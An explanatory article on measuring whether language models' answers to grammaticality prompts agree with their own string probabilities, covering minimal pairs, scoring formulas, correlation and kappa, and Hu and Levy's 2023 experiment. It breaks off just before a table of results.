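# How well a language model's grammaticality answers match its own probabilities, and how the match weakens as prompts become less direct

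## Two ways to find out what a language model knows about grammar

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. It learns to do this by predicting what comes next in a very large body of writing. Nobody writes rules of grammar into it, so researchers have to find out by experiment how much grammar it has learned. One of the two main methods is to compare the probabilities the model assigns to a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one. The other is to ask the model in plain English whether a sentence is grammatical. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) showed that the two methods can give different results for the same sentence, and researchers have since been trying to work out why and which result to trust more.

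### Tokens and string probability

A language model processes text in units called tokens. Many tokens are whole words, and others are pieces of words. For example, GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics" (Millière, 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*).

At each point in a text, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to one. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), illustrates this with the words "So long and thanks for". Its example model gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", and less to "your" and "that". To write text, the program picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the end, and computes a new distribution for the next position.

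The same numbers yield a probability for a whole sentence. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one taken given all the tokens before it (the vertical bar below means "given"):

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

In the textbook's example, "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" has a probability of 0.77 after "all", so the continuation "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Multiplying the probabilities of every word in a sentence this way gives the sentence's string probability.

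These products shrink fast. Twenty tokens with a probability of one in ten each give 10⁻²⁰, and a few paragraphs of such tokens would give a number too small for a computer's ordinary arithmetic. Researchers therefore take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, so the log probability of a sentence is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. Log probabilities are negative, and the closer one is to zero, the more probable the sentence. Subtracting one sentence's log probability from another's gives the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so a difference of zero means that the model assigns them equal probability. Every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one, so a long sentence is usually less probable than a short one, regardless of grammar.

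A model with only this training is a base model. It continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Developers make an instruction-tuned model by training a base model further on instructions and suitable responses, which makes it follow requests much more reliably. The text that a user gives a model is a prompt.

An instruction-tuned model still answers by predicting one token after another. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" should have a high probability, and after "Charles", so should "Darwin". Next-token probabilities also determine the model's answer when someone asks whether a sentence is good English. These are the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" after the question, whereas the string probability combines the probabilities of the words in the sentence itself.

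### Grammatical, acceptable, probable

A sentence is grammatical in a language if it follows that language's rules. Nobody can observe grammaticality directly, so linguists look for evidence about the rules in acceptability judgements, which are speakers' judgements of whether a sentence sounds right or wrong. Lau, Clark and Lappin (2016) describe grammaticality as the competence that underlies these judgements, and the judgements themselves as performance.

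Speakers' judgments are good but imperfect evidence about grammar, since a speaker may reject a grammatical sentence that is hard to follow, or let a mistake pass. In *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, Marvin and Linzen (2018) showed people pairs of sentences online and asked which was more acceptable. Participants picked the grammatical one 96% of the time when the subject was next to its verb ("The author laughs"), and 85% of the time when a phrase came between them ("The farmer near the parents smiles").

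Probability is different from grammaticality. Noam Chomsky's example from 1957 is "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which was very improbable before he wrote it. English speakers still recognise it as grammatical, but they do not recognise the same words in reverse as grammatical. A language model also gives some probability to every string, including ungrammatical ones. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, point out that this is desirable, because any model in real use has to cope with ungrammatical input.

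Researchers also can't set a probability threshold and count every sentence above it as grammatical. Marvin and Linzen note that a language has infinitely many grammatical sentences. Probabilities add up to one, so at most a thousand sentences can have a probability above one in a thousand. Any other threshold would also allow only a finite number of sentences above it and wrongly exclude the rest of the language.

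### The minimal pair

The usual way round this is to compare two sentences that share nearly everything. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one feature, which makes one grammatical and the other not. Linguists mark the ungrammatical one with an asterisk:

- The keys to the cabinet are on the table.
- \*The keys to the cabinet is on the table.

The sentences have the same length, the same intended meaning, and the same words apart from the verb, so most other differences that could affect their probabilities cancel out. The pair is also a usefully difficult test because the verb has to agree with "keys", but the noun just before it, "cabinet", is singular. Linguists call such a noun an agreement attractor. A program that matched each verb to the nearest noun would choose "is".

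Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, brought this test to neural language models. They collected about 1.35 million sentences with present-tense verbs from Wikipedia and kept 90% of them for testing. For each test sentence, they gave the model the words before the verb and compared the probabilities of the two verb forms, P(are) and P(is) in the example above. The model passed if it gave the higher probability to the form in the original sentence.

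Their model was an LSTM, then a standard type of network, and it failed on 6.78% of the sentences. This error rate makes the model look better than it was, because most sentences are easy. A network that received only the nouns of each sentence, and was trained directly to predict whether the coming verb was singular or plural, failed on fewer than 5%. On the sentences with the most attractors, the language model did worse than chance. Linzen and colleagues concluded that learning to predict the next word was not enough to teach agreement. That conclusion held for the networks of 2016 but not for later ones. Millière reports that BERT, a small model that uses the newer transformer design, was close to perfect on the same task, and its accuracy did not visibly drop when there were several attractors.

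Comparing one word, however, works only if the error is in a single word and everything needed to detect it comes earlier. "No students have ever lived here" is grammatical and "Most students have ever lived here" is not, but the sentences differ in their first word and the error only appears at "ever". Marvin and Linzen therefore compared the probabilities of complete sentences. They also generated about 350,000 sentence pairs from templates instead of searching a corpus, which let them control the vocabulary and include many examples of rare constructions.

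Their LSTM gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in 94% of simple agreement pairs. When a clause such as "that the parents love" came between subject and verb, the figure was 50%, which is chance. On the pairs with "no students" and "most students" it was 40%. The model's probabilities did seem to favor the grammatical sentence at the word "ever", but the ungrammatical sentence gained more elsewhere than it lost there, probably because its word combinations were more frequent. A whole-sentence comparison adds up everything that differs between two sentences, so it is a less reliable test of grammar when the sentences are less closely matched.

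Two collections of test sentences followed, and Hu and Levy later drew on both. Gauthier, Hu and colleagues (2020) set up *SyntaxGym*, a website for test suites that linguists design by hand. It measures surprisal, the negative log probability, only in the part of the sentence that matters, so the words after the verb don't affect the result. A suite can also require several comparisons to come out right together. For example, "knows" must have lower surprisal than "know" after "The farmer near the clerks", but higher surprisal after "The farmers near the clerk". A model that always favoured singular verbs would get only the first comparison right and fail the item. According to Millière, the largest version of GPT-2, a transformer from 2019, reached about 90% on the suites.

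*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) covers 12 areas of English grammar with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, which a program generated from linguists' templates. A model's score is the share of pairs in which it gives the grammatical sentence the higher string probability. GPT-2 scored 81.5%. Individual people choosing between the two sentences agreed with the linguists' labels 88.6% of the time, and a majority vote among twenty people agreed 96.4% of the time. GPT-2 was within about two points of individual people on grammatical agreement but 14 points behind on "island" effects, the restrictions on which parts of a sentence a question word can be moved out of ("Which bikes is John fixing?" is fine, and "Which is John fixing bikes?" is not).

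Warstadt and colleagues also checked whether it matters if whole sentences or only the critical words are compared. Averaged over many sets, the methods gave broadly similar results, but they differed on particular constructions. This gives more reason to trust the general approach than any single result.

The method has since spread well beyond English. *Cross-Linguistic Syntactic Evaluation of Word Prediction Models* (Mueller, Nicolai and colleagues, 2020) presents agreement tests in five languages, and *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025) generates minimal pairs for many more.

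### Asking the model

A simpler approach became popular in 2022 and 2023, when instruction-tuned models had become good enough at answering questions that a researcher could simply ask one whether a sentence was good English. A prompt that asks a model for a judgement about language is called a metalinguistic prompt. The researcher can give the model one sentence and ask for a yes or no, or give it a minimal pair and ask which sentence is better.

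People can type a metalinguistic prompt into a chat window without any programming, and Hu and Levy credit prompting with opening the testing of language models to specialists in linguistics and cognitive science. For some models, prompting was the only option, because OpenAI's programming interface did not provide token probabilities for its chat models. Two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper, the company also restricted access to these probabilities for one of its other models, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

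Prompting also resembles the way linguists test people. Marvin and Linzen's participants saw two sentences on a screen and chose the more acceptable one, and a prompt can give a model the same choice in nearly the same words. This makes it natural to compare human and model scores, and by 2023 linguists were already using models' answers to draw conclusions about what models lack.

Prompting a language model for grammaticality judgements is only partly like asking a person for them. Linguists rely on people's judgements because no instrument can measure the probability a speaker's brain gives to a sentence. A language model's probabilities can be inspected directly if its developer allows it, and its answer to a prompt is a second measurement of the same system. Using that answer as evidence of the grammar the model has learned assumes that the answer reflects those probabilities.

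Hu and Levy illustrate the two tests with the words "The keys to the cabinet". The direct test compares the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. The prompted test puts the same words inside a question about which word is most likely to come next, and compares the probabilities of "are" and "is" after the question. If the model reported its own predictions perfectly, the two tests would give identical probabilities. Nothing guarantees this, because the chain rule does not tie the probability of "are" after the sentence opening to its probability after a question that quotes the opening.

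A model's answer also depends on more than its knowledge of grammar. Hu and colleagues imagine a model whose training text never included the word "grammatical". It would have learned the same sentence structure as any other model but couldn't answer "Is this sentence grammatical?", and a wrong answer would reflect a gap in its vocabulary.

Still, the assumption is a reasonable starting point. The same learned parameters produce both the string probabilities and the answers, and whatever leads a model to put "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" could also help it pick the better of two sentences. Researchers can test this by comparing the two measures on the same model and the same sentences. For example, if a model gives "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" a higher string probability than the version with "is", they can check whether it also answers that the first sentence is better,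 and count how often the two measures agree across many such pairs.

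## How agreement between probabilities and answers is measured

Researchers compare a model's answers with its probabilities using two scores for each minimal pair. The direct score measures how strongly the model's string probabilities favour the grammatical sentence, and the prompted score measures how strongly its answer to a metalinguistic prompt favours that sentence. Both scores are positive when the model favours the grammatical sentence and negative when it favours the ungrammatical one. A statistic computed over many pairs measures how closely the two scores correspond. Hu and Levy call this item-by-item match internal consistency and distinguish it from accuracy, the share of pairs on which a method picks the sentence that linguists label grammatical.

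### The direct score

Call the grammatical sentence S₁ and the ungrammatical one S₂. The direct score, in the notation of Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, is the difference between their log probabilities:

ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

With natural logarithms, a score of 2 means that the grammatical sentence is about 7.4 times as probable as the other. If the sentences differ only in their last word, the log probability of their shared opening cancels, and the score is log P(w₁ | C) − log P(w₂ | C), where C is the opening and w₁ and w₂ are the last words of the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

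Three of the six models that Hu and Levy tested, all from the Flan-T5 family, don't provide a string probability of this kind. They were trained to fill gaps in text before their instruction training. For these models, Hu and Levy hid the words of a sentence one at a time, took the log probability the model gave to each hidden word, and added these up. They used the total in place of the chain-rule probability available from the other three models.

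A bigger complication is length. The two sentences of a pair usually have the same number of words, but they may not have the same number of tokens, because a rarer word form often splits into more pieces. The summed score therefore tends to favour the sentence with fewer tokens. The obvious correction is to divide each log probability by its sentence's number of tokens, n₁ or n₂:

per-token score = log P(S₁)/n₁ − log P(S₂)/n₂

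Dividing each sentence's log probability by its number of tokens can reverse the result. Suppose the grammatical sentence has a log probability of −21 over 11 tokens, and the ungrammatical one has −20 over 10. The summed score, grammatical minus ungrammatical, is −1, which favours the ungrammatical sentence. The per-token averages are −1.91 and −2.00, so the per-token score is +0.09, which favours the grammatical one. Division can also overcorrect for length. Once a model has seen the first piece of a word, the remaining pieces are often easy to predict, so they hardly lower the total but still increase the token count.

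Ide, Nishida and colleagues (2024), in *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments*, compared both versions with a compromise that penalises length less severely:

PenLP(s) = log P(s) / ((5 + n)/(5 + 1))^α, with α = 0.8

Ide and colleagues tested six models on BLiMP and six on CLiMP, a similar collection of Chinese pairs. For every model, the summed score was the most accurate of the three and the per-token score the least, with a gap of two to three points in English and nine to eleven in Chinese. Summed scores were still biased by length. When each sentence was put into a short template stating that it was grammatically acceptable and the whole text was scored, summed scores became less accurate as the grammatical sentence grew longer than its partner, and scores with the length penalty became less accurate as it grew shorter.

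The choice between summed and per-token scores can change accuracy by far more than a few points. Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych (2026) used both to test 19 models on 1,444 Ukrainian minimal pairs in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*. In each pair, one sentence follows the codified standard and the other breaks it. One group of pairs tests the vocative, the form a name takes when the speaker addresses that person, which is on average about half a token longer than the ordinary form. On this group, a 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 with further training on Ukrainian text was right on 56% of pairs with summed scores and 95% with per-token scores. On phrases copied from Russian, however, per-token scores lowered the 19 models' average accuracy from 77% to 65%.

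Neither rule is right in general. The choice of rule changes which sentence the probabilities favour, so it also affects the measured agreement between probabilities and answers. Babarytskyi and colleagues report results under both rules, which seems the safest practice.

### The prompted score

A yes/no prompt shows the model one sentence and asks whether it is good English, so a minimal pair needs two prompts. Let q₁ be the question about the grammatical sentence and q₂ the same question about the ungrammatical one. Hu and Levy's score compares the probability of "Yes" after each:

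ΔMeta = log P("Yes" | q₁) − log P("Yes" | q₂)

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.9 after the good sentence and 0.6 after the bad one, the score is log(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41. The model's most probable answer is "Yes" both times, so anyone reading only the answers would conclude that it accepted an ungrammatical sentence. The score is still positive because "Yes" was less probable after that sentence.

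Hu and Levy therefore calculate accuracy differently. They check whether "Yes" or "No" is more probable for each sentence, then average the success rate on grammatical sentences with the success rate on ungrammatical ones. A model that answers "Yes" to everything gets 50%, which is chance, even if its prompted scores are positive on every pair. So a model can have poor accuracy on yes/no prompts and still have high internal consistency.

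The probability of "Yes" alone can also mislead, because a model may begin its answer with some other word. Suppose "Yes" has a probability of 0.3 and "No" 0.1 after the good sentence, with the rest going to openings such as "The" or "This", while "Yes" has 0.4 and "No" 0.5 after the bad sentence. Hu and Levy's score would favour the bad sentence, even though it is the only one after which "No" is more probable than "Yes". Ide and colleagues avoid this by using P("Yes") / (P("Yes") + P("No")), which gives 0.75 for the good sentence and 0.44 for the bad one. Song and colleagues ask the model to answer "1" for acceptable or "2" for unacceptable, and subtract the log probability of "2" from that of "1" for each sentence. They then subtract the bad sentence's result from the good sentence's. This always picks the same sentence as Ide and colleagues' formula would with the same two answer tokens.

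A forced-choice prompt shows both sentences, labelled 1 and 2, and asks which is better. Models often favour one label whatever it stands for, so researchers present each pair twice. Let p₁ be the prompt with the grammatical sentence as option 1 and p₂ the prompt with it as option 2. Song and colleagues define the score as

ΔMeta = ½ [(log P("1" | p₁) − log P("2" | p₁)) + (log P("2" | p₂) − log P("1" | p₂))]

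Each half of the formula is the model's margin for the grammatical sentence in one of the two sentence orders. Averaging the halves cancels a constant preference for a label. For example, if a model favours the grammatical sentence by 0.5 and the answer "1" by 3, its margin is 3.5 when the grammatical sentence comes first and −2.5 when it comes second. The average is 0.5, the part due to the sentences.

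Ide and colleagues handled label preference differently in their forced-choice test, showing each pair once, in random order. Randomising prevents a preference for one label from systematically raising or lowering accuracy, but the preference still produces wrong answers, and a model that always gives the same letter scores about 50%. They also had to restrict the output to "A" or "B", because in early trials models often produced something else. Probability-based scores have a similar problem, since the ratio between the probabilities of "1" and "2" means little if the model is unlikely to produce either. Song and colleagues end their prompts with "My answer is", which makes a number the natural next token.

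### Order consistency

The model in the last example has an averaged score of 0.5 and so counts as correct. Yet it answers "1" in both orders, which means that it picks the grammatical sentence once and the ungrammatical one once. Babarytskyi and colleagues measure this with order consistency, the share of pairs on which the model picks the same sentence after the two change places. If m₁ and m₂ are the margins for the grammatical sentence in the two orders and N is the number of pairs,

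C = (1/N) Σ I[sign(m₁) = sign(m₂)]

where I is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it does not. A model that always picks the same sentence scores 1, and a model that answers at random scores about 0.5. A score near 0 means that the model names the same label almost every time, whichever sentence carries it.

Order consistency measures whether the answers depend on the sentences, but not whether they are right. A model that always chose the ungrammatical sentence would have a perfect score. The measure also doesn't reflect how strong each preference is, so a margin of 0.01 counts as much as a margin of 10.

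In the study by Babarytskyi and colleagues, the base version of Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters had the third-highest prompted accuracy, at 85%, but an order consistency of only 0.19. They argue that the high accuracy reflects a preference for one answer position rather than competence. This seems too strong, because their accuracy measure averages the margins from the two answer orders, so a model with only a constant label preference would be right on about half the pairs. The model probably had a weak tendency towards the standard sentence, which its label preference usually overrode. It was also right on every pair that it answered consistently. Asking such a model once will mostly show its label preference, but averaging log probabilities over both orders can recover the weaker tendency.

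Babarytskyi and colleagues then compared the two methods only for the four models with an order consistency above 0.6. They acknowledge that this threshold is a convention, and that 0.55 would have admitted one more model and 0.7 would have left only one.

### Correlation between the scores

Hu and Levy measure internal consistency with Pearson's r, the standard correlation coefficient. If dᵢ is the direct score for pair i, mᵢ is the prompted score, and a bar marks an average over all pairs,

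r = Σ (dᵢ − d̄)(mᵢ − m̄) / √[Σ (dᵢ − d̄)² × Σ (mᵢ − m̄)²]

The result is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line, 0 if there is no linear relation, and −1 if they lie on a falling line. Here are invented scores for four minimal pairs and two prompts:

| Pair | Direct score | Prompt A | Prompt B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 2 |

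Every score is positive, so the probabilities and both prompts favor the grammatical sentence all four times, and accuracy is 100% throughout. The direct scores average 3 and differ from that average by −2, −1, 0 and 3. Prompt A's scores also average 3, with differences of −2, 0, 0 and 2. The products of the paired differences add up to 4 + 0 + 0 + 6 = 10. The squared differences add up to 14 for the direct scores and 8 for prompt A, so the correlation is r = 10/√(14 × 8), or 0.94. Prompt B's scores average 2, with differences of 0, −1, 1 and 0. The products add up to 1 and the squares to 2, so r = 1/√(14 × 2), or 0.19.

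The difference comes from the sizes of the scores. The probabilities favour the grammatical sentence most strongly in pair 4 and least strongly in pair 1. Prompt A's scores follow the same pattern, but prompt B gives both pairs a score of 2. Correlation can therefore reveal a mismatch that accuracy misses, which is why Hu and Levy report both.

But r only measures how the scores vary together. Subtracting 4 from each of prompt A's scores gives −3, −1, −1 and 1. The prompt now picks the wrong sentence in three of the four pairs, but r is still 0.94. Multiplying all the scores by ten would also leave r unchanged. Hu and Levy's scatterplots include the line where the direct and prompted scores are equal, and r can be 1 even if no point falls on that line.

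A few extreme pairs can also have a large effect on r. Without pair 4, prompt B's correlation rises from 0.19 to 0.50 and prompt A's falls from 0.94 to 0.87. With hundreds of pairs, each one has less effect, but a few sentences with very large direct scores can still determine the result.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of pairs on which both methods pick the same sentence. It is a poor guide when both methods are accurate, because they will then often agree without having anything else in common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected if the methods were independent of each other,

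κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Kappa is 1 for complete agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance level, and negative for agreement below it.

Suppose that probabilities and prompting each pick the grammatical sentence in 90 of 100 pairs, and that their errors are independent. Both are right in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of pairs and both are wrong in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they agree on 82 pairs. Two methods this accurate would agree this often by chance, so kappa is (0.82 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0. If all ten errors fell on the same pairs, each method would still be 90% accurate, but they would agree on every pair and kappa would be 1.

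Song and colleagues chose kappa for this reason. Their values were low, around 0.25, even though most of their models were accurate by both methods.

The correction only works if the researcher labels the choices as "grammatical" and "ungrammatical". If a data file lists the grammatical sentence first in half the pairs and second in the other half, and the researcher records only whether each method chose the first or the second sentence, both methods choose "first" half the time. The agreement expected by chance is then 50%, and the same 82 agreements give a kappa of 0.64. The model's choices are the same, but that chance level no longer accounts for both methods' tendency to be right.

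Kappa is also unstable when errors are rare, because a single sentence pair can change it a lot. If each method is wrong on 2 of 100 pairs, kappa is about −0.02 when the methods share no errors, 0.49 when they share one, and 1 when they share both. Like order consistency, kappa doesn't measure how strong each preference is.

### Traps in reading the numbers

The direct and prompted scores have different scales, which can by itself lower r. A direct score adds up differences over a whole sentence and can be large. A score based on log P("Yes") has a narrow range when the model tends to accept every sentence. If P("Yes") is above 0.99 for both sentences in a pair, the score is within about 0.01 of zero. Comparing "Yes" with "No" removes this limit. When P("Yes") rises from 0.99 to 0.999 and "No" takes the remainder, log P("Yes") changes by only 0.009, but the difference between log P("Yes")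 and log P("No") changes by 2.3. If the prompted score uses log P("Yes") alone, its relation to the direct score may be a curve, which lowers r even when both scores put the pairs in the same order. A rank correlation would avoid this problem because it uses only the order.

Correlations are also hard to compare between tasks. In Hu and Levy's word-prediction task, both numbers are log probabilities of the same final word, one with a question before the sentence and one without. In their sentence-comparison task, one number is a difference between sentence probabilities, and the other is a difference between the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2". A lower correlation in the second task may therefore be partly due to the different quantities being correlated.

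Easy items cause problems for every measure of agreement. If both methods are right on all pairs, observed and expected agreement are both 1, so kappa is zero divided by zero. When all the pairs have nearly the same scores, small accidental differences determine Pearson's r.

Song and colleagues removed pairs on which more than 95% of their models' answers were the same, which left 294 of 1,048. This suited their purpose, which was to see whether a model's answers matched its own probabilities better than they matched those of similar models, but it also lowered the correlations. For their OLMo 2 models, an openly released family from the Allen Institute for AI, the average correlation between a model's prompted scores and its own direct scores was about 0.13 on the selected pairs and 0.36 on the full set. Much of the correlation in a full set comes from the contrast between easy pairs, where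 both scores tend to be high, and hard ones, where both are low or negative. Selecting pairs for disagreement removes most of the easy ones and with them the contrast. The 0.13 is valid for comparing models on the same 294 pairs, but a higher correlation from an unselected set doesn't show that consistency has fallen.

The opposite mistake is to treat agreement as evidence that the answers come from the model's own probabilities, when both methods may just track the right answer. Two students who have learned the same grammar will give similar answers on a test without copying, and they may find the same questions hard, so r can be high as well. Kappa corrects for the two methods' overall accuracy but not for the same questions being hard for both. Song and colleagues reduced the problem in their word-prediction experiment by adding strings of randomly chosen words, for which neither of the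 two possible endings was correct.

Equal accuracy is weaker evidence still. Babarytskyi and colleagues compared the two methods with McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs on which one method is right and the other wrong. If b is the number that only the probabilities get right and c the number that only the prompt gets right, the statistic is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

They found no significant difference for three of the four models that passed their threshold, and described this as agreement between the methods. The test can't establish agreement, because it compares only how often each method is right, and two methods can be right equally often on different pairs. In the example with 90 correct answers and independent errors, b and c are both 9 and the statistic is 1/18, far from significant, although kappa is 0.

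The fourth model, an instruction-tuned Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, was the only one to show a significant difference in accuracy between the two methods. Only the probabilities were right on 10.4% of pairs and only the prompt on 6.9%, so the methods disagreed on 17.3%. With accuracies of 77% for the probabilities and 73% for the prompt, this gives a kappa of about 0.54, so the methods still agreed well above chance.

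### Which models allow the measurement

The direct score requires the probability of a sentence that the researcher supplies, while the prompted score requires only the probabilities of the possible answers at the start of the model's reply. Companies that offer models through an online interface may provide only one of these kinds of probability, or neither.

For some models, OpenAI used to let researchers submit a sentence, request no new text, and get the sentence back with the log probability of each token. *Possible bug?*, a post on the company's developer forum, describes using this method with text-davinci-003, one of the models that Hu and Levy tested, and getting different numbers each time from the same request. A 2023 restriction removed this option for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

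By 2026 OpenAI's interface could return log probabilities for text generated by some of its newer models. The forced-choice formula needs the probabilities of both "1" and "2", so a prompted score can be computed only if the interface also returns the probability of the answer the model did not choose. In early 2026 the interface did not do this reliably. In a forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user found that GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives per token, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 gave a server error for any request for two or more. A later post reported that GPT-5.4 returned twenty, but that GPT-5.4 mini still failed.

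OpenAI's newest models provide less access to log probabilities. The entry for 3 September 2026 in the company's *Changelog* announces GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model, and states that the model does not support log probabilities. According to *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's guide for developers, requests for log probabilities work with the GPT-6 family only when "reasoning effort" is set to "none", so that the model answers without working through the question first. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have the "none" option, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't. Researchers may be able to calculate a prompted score for the three models that have it, but they can't calculate the direct score for a supplied sentence, because the log probabilities cover only the text that the model writes.

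Studies of internal consistency therefore rely mostly on open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with enough computing power can run them and read every probability. Song and colleagues tested 21 of these, from 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. Babarytskyi and colleagues also used only open-weight models, none larger than 12 billion parameters. They point out that Ukrainian-language products often use closed models, which people outside the company can test only by prompting, without being able to check the answers against string probabilities.

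Running the model oneself can introduce numerical errors. Babarytskyi and colleagues used small graphics processors and stored many models' parameters at reduced precision, but did not measure how much this changed the log probabilities. With three 12-billion-parameter models, the calculation exceeded the range of the number format and returned "not a number" for all 1,444 pairs, without an error message. A program comparing those values would have recorded every pair as wrong. The researchers noticed the problem and repeated the calculation in a format with a wider range.

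## The 2023 experiment in which agreement fell as prompts became less direct

In a study presented at the EMNLP conference in December 2023, Hu and Levy tested six models on four tasks, with three different prompts for each task. They found that the correlation between direct and prompted measurements fell as the prompts became less direct. Researchers still build on that finding. For example, *Production and Perception in LLMs* (2026) gives it as a reason for using token probabilities instead of asking models for judgements. The averages in the 2023 study support the finding, but the results for individual models are much less regular. A less direct prompt also differs from a direct one in several ways, so the study can't show which difference matters.

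### Four tasks and six models

Word prediction is the task closest to a language model's training. Hu and Levy removed the last word of each sentence and recorded the log probability that the model gave to that word. One set of sentences has 384 short statements of fact about familiar things, such as "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large wings". These are simpler than most text, and the models might have seen them in training because they had been public since 2018. The other set has 222 items, each joining the headline and first sentence of a US news article from 20 to 26 March 2023. The six models are unlikely to have seen these articles, because the Flan-T5 models came out in 2022 and the training data of the OpenAI models ended in June 2021 or earlier.

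The word comparison task has 395 pairs of sentences, one plausible and one not, that differ only in the last word, such as "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview". Both sentences are grammatical, so the task tests what the model has learned about ordinary events.

Only the other two tasks test grammar. Both use the same 735 minimal pairs, so their direct scores are the same. Of these pairs, 345 come from SyntaxGym, with 15 from each of 23 test suites, and 390 come from BLiMP, with 30 from each of 13 categories. SyntaxGym normally measures surprisal in one part of a sentence, so Hu and Levy rebuilt its items as pairs of whole sentences. They left out the suites with the most complicated success criteria. In the sentence judgement task, the model gets a yes/no prompt for each sentence. In the sentence comparison task, it gets a forced-choice prompt with both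 sentences, once in each order.

Three of the models belong to the Flan-T5 family and have 80 million, 780 million and 3 billion parameters. The other three came from OpenAI. Hu and Levy describe text-curie-001 as a plain language model at its core. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 further on example responses. For text-davinci-003, it added reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for responses that people prefer. The prompts included no worked examples, and none of the models was a chat model.

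### The three prompts

Each task has a direct test and three metalinguistic prompts, called here the simple question, the instruction and the complex question. The table gives their wording for two of the tasks. Square brackets mark where the tested text goes.

| Method | Word prediction | Sentence judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | [opening] | [sentence] |
| Simple question | "What word is most likely to come next in the following sentence?" [opening] | "Is the following sentence a good sentence of English?" [sentence] "Respond with either Yes or No as your answer." |
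| Instruction | "You are a helpful writing assistant. Tell me what word…" [opening] | "You are a helpful writing assistant. Tell me if…" [sentence], then the same request for Yes or No |
| Complex question | "Here is the beginning of an English sentence:" [opening] "What is the best next word? Answer:" | "Here is a sentence:" [sentence] "Is the sentence a good sentence of English?", then the request for Yes or No and "Answer:" |

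The word-comparison prompts follow the word-prediction pattern but also name the two candidates, as in "(arrow, or interview)?". The sentence-comparison prompts number the two sentences and ask which is the better English sentence.

Hu and Levy order the prompts by the distance between the tested text and the point where the model has to answer. The distance is shortest in the simple question and longest in the complex question. They place the instruction between the two, but by their own criterion it should tie with the simple question, since it differs only in the words before the tested text.

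They also order the tasks by similarity to word prediction, with word comparison the closest, then sentence judgement, then sentence comparison. They call this ordering intuitive and partial, and don't measure how similar the tasks are. A prompt can therefore be "less direct" because of its wording or because of its task.

### Accuracy

The direct and prompted methods gave different results on all four tasks, and the direct method was nearly always at least as accurate as the prompts. For word prediction, accuracy means the average log probability of the word that actually ended the sentence. There were a few exceptions. On word prediction, the smallest Flan-T5 did best with the instruction, and the largest did relatively well with the complex question. On word comparison, the two davinci models did relatively well with the complex question.

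Part of the accuracy gap on sentence judgement probably arises because the prompts are scored more strictly. The probability test only requires the model to give the grammatical sentence of a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one, whereas the yes/no prompts require it to accept the first and reject the second.

Hu and Levy also found that showing a model both sentences helps, but this benefit seems to depend on how researchers score the answers. In their experiment, every model that performed above chance was more accurate on sentence comparison than on sentence judgement. But the forced-choice prompt both shows the model the two sentences and removes its need for a boundary between good and bad ones. Ide and colleagues removed that need from their yes/no test by checking which sentence of a pair gave "Yes" the higher normalised probability. Scored this way, yes/no prompts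 beat forced choice on BLiMP for five of six models. The base version of Qwen2, for example, was right on 89.0% of pairs with yes/no prompts and 80.8% with forced choice. A preference for one label explains part of that gap. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) again found an advantage for forced choice, and attributes it to the model seeing both sentences.

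Hu and Levy also ran a preliminary test in Mandarin Chinese, with text-davinci-003 only. It used recent news articles, a set of Chinese minimal pairs, and prompts translated by a native speaker. As in English, the direct method gave the real last word a higher probability than the prompts did, and accuracy was better when the prompt showed both sentences. On sentence comparison, the direct method was right on about 60% of pairs and the prompts on about 80%, the reverse of the usual English result.

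Hu and Levy suggest that a model that OpenAI optimised for English may be poor at scoring a Chinese sentence with no context, and that the prompts helped by putting more Chinese text before the sentence. Ide and colleagues' results make this plausible as only part of the explanation. Their template, which adds a statement that the sentence is grammatically acceptable, raised accuracy for every model they tested in Chinese, but only by 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points. These newer models already scored above 80% without the statement, so they had less room to improve. The Mandarin test measured accuracy, not correlation, so it gives no evidence on whether agreement weakens with less direct prompts in Chinese.

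Hu and Levy conclude that a model's wrong answer to a metalinguistic prompt does not prove that it lacks the grammatical knowledge. The accuracy results are enough to support this conclusion, but the claim that agreement falls as prompts become less direct depends on the correlations.

### Correlation

These are Hu and Levy's values of Pearson's r, averaged over models and datasets:

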